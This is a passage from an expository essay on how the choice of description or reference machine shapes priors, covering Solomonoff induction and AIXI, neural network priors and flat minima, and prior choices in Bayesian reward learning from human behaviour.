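Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an extreme example. Let s be a particular record of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s when its input is 0, and simulates the ordinary machine when its input begins with 1. This second machine is also universal, because it can run any program for the ordinary machine with a 1 added in front. But on this machine, s has a probability above 1/2. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million bits.

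Nobody would choose that machine, and Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ much less. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) traces sixty years of opinion on the size of the difference. In 1965 Kolmogorov suggested hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. In 1977 Leonid Levin pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only a difference of tens of bits is acceptable. He proposed a specific machine and thought that one version of it might achieve this, but nobody seems to have used the machine since.

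Later work has not confirmed Levin's hope. John Tromp designed an unusually compact language whose universal program takes only 425 bits, but the constant he proved for a standard theorem about the complexity of pairs of strings is still 1,876 bits. Bauwens and colleagues roughly estimate constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on interpreters from the 1980s, which sometimes fitted into a few kilobytes.

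Whether 10,000 bits is a lot depends on the problem. It is about a page of text, so it hardly affects how well one can compress a library, but it shifts prior odds by a factor with more than 3,000 digits. Bauwens and colleagues discuss a case in between, using complexity to decide whether a result is too strange to be chance. A thousand zeros in a row is as probable as any other sequence of a thousand fair coin tosses, but it is suspicious because its description is so short. They propose multiplying the probability of the event by 2^C, where C is its complexity. Smaller values are stronger evidence against chance.

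An event with complexity 100 and probability 2^(−1,000) then scores 2^(−900), while one with complexity 1,000 and probability 2^(−2,000) scores 2^(−1,000). The lower score makes the second event more convincing, but a machine on which its description is just over 100 bits longer would reverse the ranking. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope for any particular complexity measure as a standard of statistical proof in court.

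They also show how easy it is to tailor a machine. A universal machine can reserve a 10-bit code for each of a hundred chosen functions, so applying any of them adds only 10 bits to a description. They suggest this as a way to get small constants in mathematical proofs, where it is harmless. But someone could do the same for a hundred favourite hypotheses, giving each a prior probability of about one in a thousand. The machine would still be universal, and an interpreter for the original language would take only 10 bits.

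Choosing a familiar language because the known laws of physics are fairly short in it may be a sensible way to choose a tool, but it uses evidence about the world to choose what is supposed to be the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a language's past success cannot be the ultimate justification for using it. If every possible series of problems is equally probable, we learn nothing about the next one from solving the earlier ones. Someone who expects a successful language to keep succeeding already has a prior that favours such continuity.

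*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how people working on the mathematical theory usually avoid choosing a universal machine by stating only results that hold for all of them. This works well for results about limits, but it cannot give the probability of any particular finite sequence, because for sequences of a given length there are universal machines that distribute the probability in almost any way. Halpern and Koller's requirement that conclusions agree under every faithful translation similarly left little that could be inferred.

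### An agent that never finds out

A predictor with a bad reference machine recovers because it keeps seeing data that contradict its expectations. An agent that chooses its own actions may never see such data. Leike and Hutter show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. Rewards are scaled so that an agent's total is always between 0 and 1.

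The construction starts with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and an ordinary universal prior ξ. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of zero forever. They then mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. This mixture is still a universal prior, because it gives some weight to every computable environment, and so it corresponds to some universal machine.

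If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% confident that it is in ν. While it does nothing, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so what it sees can't change that confidence. If it does anything else, it can expect a reward of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, because it can get a reward only if it is in ξ. So as long as ξ predicts a reward above 0.01 for doing nothing, the agent will do nothing. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

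As in the disease survey, more data of the same kind cannot help, because AIXI learns to predict only the results of actions it takes. In a game with one point for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it predicts well, because threats to later rewards then have no effect.

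The constants can be small. Leike and Hutter calculate that the original machine's programs need at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic machine. For ε = 0.01 that is 7 bits. Running the dogmatic machine's programs on the original machine takes about as many extra bits as describing the original machine, the policy and ε, which can be few if all three are simple. So even if natural machines differed by only a few hundred bits, as Kolmogorov hoped, that alone would not rule out this kind of failure.

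Another of their machines makes the agent indifferent to everything it does. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m steps, the first m bits of each program determine the steps at which the machine swaps the two actions. Since these bits are random, the agent's choices have no effect on what it expects to happen, and every policy is equally good. This construction makes the original machine's programs m bits longer.

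Leike and Hutter also conclude that a measure of intelligence can depend heavily on the choice of machine. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same machine as the agent. But an AIXI built on a different machine can score close to the minimum, and if the test uses certain machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

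Forcing the agent to explore reduces its dependence on the prior. Tor Lattimore designed an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible from the situations it reaches, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and one of them may trap it permanently. The agent would still count as successful if it then did as well as possible inside the trap.

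### Müller's search for a preferred machine

Müller tried to justify the intuition that some machines are more natural than others. The machine that prints the million tosses on input 0 needs only one extra bit to simulate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the first. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate.

To turn this into a probability, Müller let machines imitate one another at random. The process starts with any universal machine and feeds it a random bit. The machine, now waiting for the rest of its input, may behave like a different computer. The process then repeats, following only paths that lead to universal machines. If in the long run it spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, whatever the starting point, those shares would be a natural weighting. One could then average Solomonoff's prior over all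 machines with these weights.

The process does not settle down. Müller constructs an infinite series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, .... Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The probability of moving to the next machine in the series is 1/2 at the first step, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. The infinite product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so the process has at least that probability of never returning to where it started. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

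The failure also has a more general cause. If we rename the output strings of every machine by any computable rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1, this doesn't change which machines can imitate which, or how many bits they need. A weighting based only on imitation must therefore give a string the same probability as all its renamed versions. Since a string can have infinitely many of these, each must have probability zero. Titelbaum's theorem is based on a similar argument about exchanging predicates such as *grue* rather than strings.

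Müller finds that the process does settle down for some restricted sets of machines. In one example, every machine resets to a chosen universal computer whenever a particular word appears in the input. But renaming the outputs of such a set gives another set that works equally well, so someone still has to choose between them. The same ambiguity arises when physicists encode the state of a gas as a string. They can list either positions or velocities first, and the two strings may have different complexities.

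Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. The symmetry argument supports this for methods that look only at how machines imitate one another. Some other criterion might still single out a machine, such as how easy it is to build from physical parts. Using that criterion would require a separate argument for why easily built machines should determine what we expect of the world.

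### Mixing machines, or adding a library

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) puts a prior on the machines themselves and updates it on training examples. If the machine that generated the examples starts with a weight of one in a million, the total extra loss is at most 20 bits however many examples there are, so the average extra loss per example approaches zero as examples are added.

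This does not avoid the original choice. Young proves that any such mixture of Solomonoff priors is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, and that suitable weights on the machines can produce any Solomonoff prior. Averaging over Bertrand's answers ran into the same difficulty.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a prior that favours predictors that are accessible, given everything a person already has, rather than simple in any absolute sense. The full text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters to write out, but someone with internet access can download it with a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues formalise this by giving the reference machine a library, which could be a snapshot of the whole internet, and measuring the length of programs that can use it.

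Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff's prior by at most the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the library, plus a constant that depends only on the machine. Someone who knows next year's sports results can do better, but nobody can get that advantage through programming skill alone. The researchers conclude that we need not worry about having the wrong universal computer, because any better one we have access to will be in the library.

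This is a strong reply for long-run prediction, and it explains why a specialist's language can have a legitimate advantage. It is less helpful for the odds between two hypotheses, because the length of the directions to something in the library depends on where it is. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book. Directions to a particular book there are about as long as the book itself, unless it is somewhere easy to describe, such as a copy of *Hamlet* that the librarians have put on an altar. Two people with the same books on different shelves could therefore give the same hypothesis very different weights. If one needs 20 more bits than the other to point to it, their weights again differ by a factor of about a million.

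### Convergence or computability

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method exactly. Finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing which programs will eventually print it, and no general procedure can determine that. Supporters usually answer that computers can approximate the method.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this answer conflicts with the reply to the worry about language. The choice of machine supposedly does not matter because predictions from different machines converge. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the exact prior, so someone who relies on approximations cannot appeal to that convergence. Tom Sterkenburg's 2018 thesis reached a similar conclusion. Young reports that it found no computable approximation can have any of the method's optimality properties.

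For any computable rule that predicts the next bit, there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly. Each bit of the sequence is the one to which the rule assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable because the rule is. The rule never assigns the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. A predictor designed for this sequence has no loss, so the gap between their total losses grows without limit. The exact Solomonoff prior would fall behind that predictor by only a fixed number of bits.

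A supporter can keep the exact prior as an ideal against which to compare real methods, as both Young and Ebtekar and colleagues do. An ideal can be useful without being computable, and an approximation can still predict well on the sequences people encounter. But how well it predicts them has to be tested, because the invariance theorem does not cover this, and the ideal still depends on the choice of reference machine.

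## What prior does a neural network have?

People who want a computable predictor usually train a neural network, and they rarely write down a prior over the hypotheses it can express. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights, and the distribution they are drawn from is a prior on weights. Each setting of the weights computes a function from inputs to outputs, so a prior on weights implies a prior on functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map.

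A single unit shows how different the two priors can be. Let its input x be 0 or 1, and let its output be 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit can compute only four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. The output depends on the sign of b when x = 0, and on the sign of w + b when x = 1. If w and b are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, these signs agree three quarters of the time. Each constant function therefore has a probability of 3/8, and copying and reversing have 1/8 each. Drawing w and b uniformly from −1 to 1 gives the same probabilities. A flat prior on functions would instead give each function a probability of 1/4.

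Now suppose we write the two inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The outputs then depend on the signs of b − w and b + w, which are independent, so each of the four functions has probability 1/4. Rewriting the inputs has changed the prior on functions, even though the prior on weights is the same.

### The most probable weights

Most training methods look for one good setting of the weights. A common technique, weight decay, pulls the weights towards zero along the way, and its usual justification is a Gaussian (normal) prior. If each weight θᵢ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ², then

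log posterior = log likelihood − Σ θᵢ²/(2σ²) + constant

The sum is the penalty that weight decay imposes on large weights. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|θ|/b), similarly leads to a penalty on the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

The Gaussian and Laplace priors are both maximum entropy priors. With a base measure that is flat over the weights, Jaynes's formula gives the Gaussian if we fix the average of θ² at σ², and the Laplace if we fix the average of |θ|. The prior therefore depends on which variables and constraint we choose. This account fits large modern networks less well, because they are usually trained with "decoupled" weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*,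 points out that this breaks the match with a Gaussian prior.

Looking for the single most probable setting adds another dependence on the choice of variables. Suppose a coin lands heads once in three tosses and the prior for its chance of heads θ is flat. The posterior density is proportional to θ(1 − θ)², which peaks at θ = 1/3. Changing variables to the log-odds, log[θ/(1 − θ)], multiplies the density by θ(1 − θ), giving θ²(1 − θ)³, which peaks at θ = 2/5. Changing variables to θ² instead puts the peak at θ = 0. All three densities describe the same distribution, so the probability of heads on the next toss, which is an average over that distribution, is 2/5 in every case.

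*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) shows that a suitable change of variables can make any setting of a model's weights the most probable one. In one of its examples, a curve consists of two bumps with heights exp(θ_L) and exp(θ_R), and each θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Under this prior, the most probable value of each θ is 0, which gives a height of 1, but the most probable height is exp(−1.44), or about 0.24.

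### The most probable function

Qiu and colleagues therefore study a search for the most probable function. They define the log density of a function as

log p(f) = log p(θ) − ½ log det J(θ)

The matrix J(θ) measures how much the network's outputs change when its weights θ change slightly, averaged over some distribution of inputs. Dividing the probability density p(θ) by √det J(θ) gives the ratio p/m from Jaynes's continuous entropy formula, with √det J(θ) as the base measure m. Reparametrizing the weights multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change, and the most probable function stays the same.

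The arbitrary choice is now the input distribution, because it determines which differences between functions count. In one experiment the test inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and the method made worse predictions when J(θ) averaged only over inputs between −0.1 and 0.1.

Symmetry causes a more serious problem. If two units in the same layer have identical weights, raising one unit's weights slightly and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the outputs almost unchanged. The determinant is then zero and the density is infinite, whatever the data. Almost every network has such settings, so Qiu and colleagues use an approximation that avoids the infinities. The approximation had lower error than the ordinary method on seven of eight small regression problems, but the gains on images were slight. For a network trained on one large image collection and retrained on another, accuracy rose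 from 96.3% to 96.4%.

*Maximum Probability Theorem* (Marvasti, Marvasti and colleagues, 2019) scores a model by its predictions instead of placing a prior on its weights. The score is the smallest value of P(v)/P(v | model) over all outcomes v, where P(v) is the prior probability of v. If heads and tails have equal prior probability, a fair-coin model scores 1 and a model that gives heads 0.9 scores 5/9. Relabelling the model's parameters doesn't change the score, but splitting an outcome can. If tails is divided into two cases and all three outcomes get prior probability 1/3, the fair coin scores only 2/3, and a coin that lands heads a third of the time scores highest.

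### Flat and sharp minima

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize its error. Many researchers expect the network to perform better on new data if the minimum it reaches is flat, meaning that the error stays low when the weights change slightly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that the usual measures of flatness depend on how the network is parameterized.

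In a network with two weights and the output w₂ × max(0, w₁x), multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten leaves every output unchanged. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)² for positive w₁. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero error and compute the same function, but the curvature in the steepest direction is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. A Gaussian prior with variance 1 also gives the first setting about 2 × 10²¹ times the density of the second.

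Dinh and colleagues prove that in networks of this type, rescaling can make any minimum with some curvature arbitrarily sharp. If flatness instead means the volume of the connected region with low error, every minimum is infinitely flat, because its rescaled copies form a region of infinite volume. More general changes of variable can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others. They trace the problem to the theoretical case for flat minima, which relied on relative entropy. Unlike flatness, relative entropy does not depend on the choice of variables.

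This does not refute the observed link between flatness and performance. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that later work has continued to find it, and ordinary training is not designed to rescale weights in ways that make flatness misleading. But the paper also reports artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat models performed perfectly on new data, so flatness is at best a clue to performance within a familiar parameterization.

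### Random networks and simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated a network's prior on functions by sampling up to ten billion random settings of its weights and counting how often each function appeared. The network had seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one binary output. It therefore had 128 possible inputs, which allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A curve that fitted the counts closely implied that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on the overall curve.

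The functions that appeared most often were all simple. To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and calculated the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when repeated patterns make the string easy to compress. They used this measure as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed.

That experiment could not show that the bias towards simplicity made networks predict well, because the researchers had no way to vary the bias much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it by using a ten-layer network with a different type of unit and drawing its weights from Gaussians whose width σ ranged from 1 to 8. Wider Gaussians weaken the bias. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 random starting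 points. For simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8, but for very complex targets both did badly.

This happens because complex functions are individually less probable but far more numerous. Roughly 2ᴷ functions have complexity K. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability, which is close to what the researchers observed at σ = 1. If the probabilities fell only slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions with complexity 120 would together get about 1,000 times the probability of those with complexity 20. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the complex ones outnumbered them by an even larger factor. In a test with 100 training inputs, none of 10,000 solutions had a complexity much above 70 at σ = 1, and none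 had a complexity much below 70 at σ = 8.

Each Gaussian in this experiment is the maximum entropy prior for its own variance, so maximum entropy does not help us choose between them. Mingard and colleagues found similar effects with photographs and handwritten digits, where networks with wider Gaussians or more layers made more errors. They could measure these effects only indirectly, since nobody can count the functions of such large networks.

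### No free lunch

Mingard and colleagues also considered a learner that picks a function uniformly at random from all those that fit the 64 training examples. There are 2⁶⁴ of these, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Exactly half of them output 1 on any given new input, so the learner does no better than chance on new inputs.

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to every learning method. If all target functions are equally likely, every method has the same average error on inputs outside the training data. For any new input, we can pair each target function with the one that differs from it only at that input. Both functions produce the same training data, so the method makes the same prediction for both and is right about exactly one.

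Counting all targets equally means adopting a uniform prior over functions, which is the maximum entropy prior when there are no constraints. It resembles the uniform prior over sequences of coin tosses, under which past tosses also give no information about future ones. The theorem therefore shows only that learning from examples is impossible under this particular prior. A maximum entropy prior over the weights of a suitable network, with a suitable variance, allows a great deal of learning.

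The bias towards simple functions resembles Solomonoff's prior. For networks that can apply their layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision, Musat proved that the minimum total size of the weights needed to compute a function is proportional to K/log₂ K in the limit of large K, where K is now the function's Kolmogorov complexity. For these networks, finding the smallest weights that fit the data is therefore close to finding the shortest program that does.

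However, this holds only for the best setting, not for the whole distribution. If one draws the weights independently, then as the network grows, either networks with small weights become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever outputs anything. One also cannot give each function a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the smallest weights that compute it. The number of functions grows as 2ᴷ while the penalty grows only with K/log₂ K, so the probabilities sum to infinity.

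### How much does the optimizer add?

The experiments with random weights describe a trained network only if training picks roughly at random from the settings that fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed this, and Mingard and colleagues found that it held approximately for their small network. Guess-and-check makes this random choice exactly. It draws weights from the prior until a setting fits all the training examples, which is the same as sampling from the posterior by Bayes' rule. Actual training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The volume hypothesis is the claim that the two methods perform about equally well because good settings take up most of the available space.

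Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that studies for and against the hypothesis had used different amounts of data. Guess-and-check had performed worse than gradient descent in an experiment with at most 32 training examples, while a study with much more data had supported the hypothesis. They tested the range in between, using networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1 and a uniform prior over all settings of those weights. They wanted to estimate how many settings fit the training images perfectly and reached each level of accuracy on new ones. Guessing would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk that steers away from common results, though some runs still took more than three weeks.

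Their basic network, with about 76,000 weights, had the following accuracy on new images from ten categories:

| Training images | Digits, random weights | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random weights | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Chance accuracy is 10%, so the prior on weights achieves a lot without gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. It does shrink in percentage points, but the trend is less clear for the digits when measured by the ratio of errors. With 30 images, random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It also fell for the digits, from 1.6 to 1.4,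 when gradient descent used small batches, as it usually does.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence for the volume hypothesis. Networks that researchers deliberately trained to perform badly on new data occupied a smaller volume of weight space than normally trained ones.

A theoretical result limits how general the hypothesis can be. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a large table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from a few measurements. It proves that guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. In a very wide linear network, each number in the table is the sum of many independent products, so the numbers become nearly independent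 and the known ones give almost no information about the rest. This is close to the situation in the no-free-lunch theorem. Making a linear network deeper eventually makes guess-and-check perfect, because a product of many random matrices tends to have a simple pattern itself. Gradient descent did well in both cases.

The optimizer is therefore part of a network's effective prior, and how much it contributes depends on the architecture and the amount of data. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

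### What performance can test

Machine learning thus has a practical way to choose a description. Engineers determine the description by choosing an architecture, an input encoding, a starting distribution and an optimizer, then measure errors on held-out data. Someone who tried both σ = 1 and σ = 8 on simple targets would soon settle on σ = 1. Qiu and colleagues likewise ask whether dependence on the parameterization matters much in practice, since people developed their models and training methods around the standard parameterizations.

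A prior chosen in this way already contains evidence from earlier tasks, so it does not represent the complete ignorance that Jaynes had in mind. It works because the targets people care about tend to have structure. Mingard and colleagues infer from the success of neural networks in science that the networks' biases match something deep about the natural world. This inference is reasonable, but it is a conclusion about the world, so it cannot serve as a starting point that assumes nothing.

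Performance can also test a prior only where somebody knows the right answers. Suppose we train the single unit from the start of this section to output 1 for the first input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the probability that the second output is also 1 rises to 3/4, but if they are −1 and 1, it stays at 1/2. The unit fits the training data perfectly with either encoding. Over hundreds of similar tasks, an engineer could count how often the two correct outputs match and choose the encoding accordingly. That record helps with a new kind of task only if the task resembles the old ones.

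## What happens when an AI system puts a prior on human values?

An engineer can test a neural network's prior by comparing the network's predictions with known answers. Nobody has such answers for what a person values, so a system that learns values from behaviour depends more on its prior, which in turn depends on how the designer writes values down.

Suppose a household robot can either vacuum a room or leave its owner in peace for an hour. Let w be the value of the quiet hour divided by the value of the clean room. The robot knows only that w is between 0.1 and 10. If w is uniform over that range, the probability that the owner prefers quiet (w > 1) is 9/9.9, or 0.91. But the designer could just as well have used 1/w, the value of the clean room divided by the value of the quiet hour, which has the same range. If 1/w is uniform, the probability that the owner prefers quiet is 0.09, and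 if log w is uniform, it is 0.5.

The owner's choice of quiet over a clean room shows that w exceeds 1, but not how large w is. Given that choice, the probability that one quiet hour is worth more than three clean rooms is 0.78, 0.26 or 0.52 under the three priors, respectively.

Scale symmetry and equal treatment of the two goods both favour log w, but a robot that maximises expected value still has to choose a unit. When log w is uniform, w and 1/w both average 2.15, so the robot will keep quiet if it measures value in clean rooms and start vacuuming if it measures value in quiet hours.

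### Priors on reward weights

Researchers usually represent a person's values as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. A common form is a weighted sum of features:

r = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

For a delivery robot, f₁ might be the time a trip takes and f₂ the damage to the floor. In Bayesian reward learning, the system puts a prior on the weights θ and updates it by observing what people do. For example, in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) fixed the weight on reaching a goal at 2 and gave a simulated robot a uniform prior over the weights on touching lava and on each step taken. Fixing one weight sets the unit for the others, as measuring value in clean rooms did.

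The list of features also affects the prior. Suppose each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. With one feature for time and one for damage, each is equally likely to have the larger weight in absolute value. Now suppose the designer lists scratches and dents separately, although they always occur together in equal numbers. The total weight on damage is then the sum of two weights, with variance 2, and the probability that damage matters more than time rises to 0.61.

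Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had to choose a prior for a simulated taxi driver on a grid of 25 cells. Entering a cell normally costs one point, but up to five cells are free, and the learner has to work out which. Cundy and Filan mention about 6.7 million possible reward functions. That matches the number of ordered lists of up to five cells, which counts each set of five cells 120 times. There are only 68,406 different sets. They made neither the lists nor the sets equally probable, and instead put a uniform prior on the number of free cells:

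| What gets equal probability | No free cells | Five free cells |
|---|---|---|
| Each number of free cells, from 0 to 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Each set of free cells | 0.000015 | 0.78 |
| Each ordered list of free cells | 0.00000015 | 0.95 |

### The Boltzmann-rational model

To learn from behaviour, a system also needs a model of how a person with given values would choose. The most common one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person picks option c from a set of options C with probability

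P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summed over all c′ in C

The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and if β is very large, the person almost always picks the best one. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show that the model can cover many kinds of behaviour. For example, it can treat switching off a robot as a choice not to let it carry on, and lining up shoes by the door as a choice not to leave them scattered.

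The formula is a maximum entropy distribution. Suppose we know a person's rewards and that their choices earn R on average, but nothing else about how they choose. We then maximise the entropy of the choices subject to Σ P(c) r(c) = R, which is the problem of Jaynes's die with reward in place of the number of spots. The solution is proportional to exp(β r(c)), where β is the multiplier. Jeon and colleagues derive the model this way for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. The further R falls below the best available reward, the smaller β becomes.

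Inverse reinforcement learning is the general name for working out a reward function from behaviour. In the maximum entropy version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, we start without knowing the rewards. We record the average of each feature over the paths a person took, then find the highest-entropy distribution over paths with the same averages. If actions have predictable results, it is

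P(path) = exp(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …) / Z

The method interprets the multipliers θ as reward weights. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), this is equivalent to assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational. The method produces a single estimate of the weights, so the designer never has to write down a prior on them. In large problems, this estimate is also easier to compute than a whole posterior.

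However, there is still a base measure over the options. Suppose a traveller chooses among six hotels, rated one to six stars, and averages 4.5 stars. The calculation for Jaynes's die gives a multiplier of 0.371, which now represents the value of an extra star. This assumes that a traveller who didn't care about stars would pick each hotel equally often. That assumption is doubtful if the town has one hotel with one star and ten with six, and some of the apparent taste for luxury may then only reflect what was available.

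### Red buses and blue buses

Someone drives to work half the time and takes the bus the other half. If the options are "car" and "bus", the Boltzmann-rational model implies that they have equal rewards. Suppose instead that the designer lists "red bus" and "blue bus", which the person takes equally often. With β = 1,

P(car) = exp(r_car) / [exp(r_car) + 2 exp(r_bus)] = 1/2

so the reward for the car must exceed the reward for the bus by ln 2, or 0.69. With ten colours of bus, the gap would be ln 10, or 2.30. The person's behaviour hasn't changed, but they now seem to prefer driving. The error also affects predictions. If the rewards really are equal, the model with two buses predicts that the person will drive only a third of the time.

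Writing the base measure explicitly shows where the gap comes from:

P(c) ∝ m(c) exp(β r(c))

The usual model sets m to 1 for every option on the list. Setting it to 1/2 for each bus removes the gap. But we cannot infer m by watching someone choose from a fixed list, because doubling m for an option has the same effect as adding (ln 2)/β to its reward. Watching for more mornings doesn't help, but changing the options might. If the blue buses stop running and the person still drives half the time, they were not treating the colours as separate options.

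*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind with 80 people recruited online, three of whom were excluded for failing an attention test. One group saw a grid with two equally short paths around an obstacle, one on each side, and 47.5% chose the left path. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. If the three right-hand paths count as separate options, 23% of this group should go left. If they count as one, the share should stay at 47.5%.

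The observed share was 41%, or 15 people. A statistical test rejected the 23% but not the 47.5%. The test treated the first group's percentage as exact, although it came from only 40 people, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. Taken at face value, the 41% implies that the three similar paths counted as about 1.3 options.

Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each option's weight by the density of similar options around it, which amounts to using a base measure that is low where options crowd together. They acknowledge as a limitation that someone has to choose the features that define similarity. In their simulations, the models with and without this correction each inferred rewards better when the simulated people followed that same model, so the correction helps only if people do group similar options.

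They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug. An arm can take too many paths to list, so the calculation compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. In one task, people had to keep the mug away from a laptop. When the samples had 10 to 100 paths, the standard model's conclusions from a single demonstration varied more from sample to sample than the corrected model's did. With 300 or more paths, the difference disappeared. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, though, the corrected model's conclusions varied more.

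### What could the person have done?

A list of options can also contain things the person could not do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of an inexperienced user who steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee. The best the user can do is spill 75% of the coffee. The robot starts with equal probabilities for two opposite rewards, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling.

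Suppose the robot models the user as choosing to spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. The reward is the share spilled if the user wants to spill, and minus that share if the user wants the cup upright, with β = 5. After one demonstration in which the user spills 75%, the robot assigns probability 0.92 to the user wanting to spill. If it had listed only the two options the user really had, spilling 75% or 100%, it would have assigned probability 0.78 to the user wanting the cup upright.

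More demonstrations don't correct the mistake. After three identical ones, the robot's probability that the user wants to spill is above 0.999. The data outweigh the prior, as usual, but the robot still learns the wrong reward because it started with the wrong list.

Freedman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a shopper buys expensive peanuts because their flashy packaging kept the shopper from noticing the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. To measure such effects, the researchers put simulated people and robots in four gridworlds with patches of lava. Each person chose the best path from one set, while the robot assumed the person had chosen from another. The researchers compared this robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the true set.

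The median loss was zero for every type of error, so a wrong list often did no harm. But when each list had paths that the other lacked and the best path was only on the robot's list, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. The person's choice could then be the worst path on the robot's list, which led the robot to conclude that the person wanted long paths through lava when they wanted the opposite.

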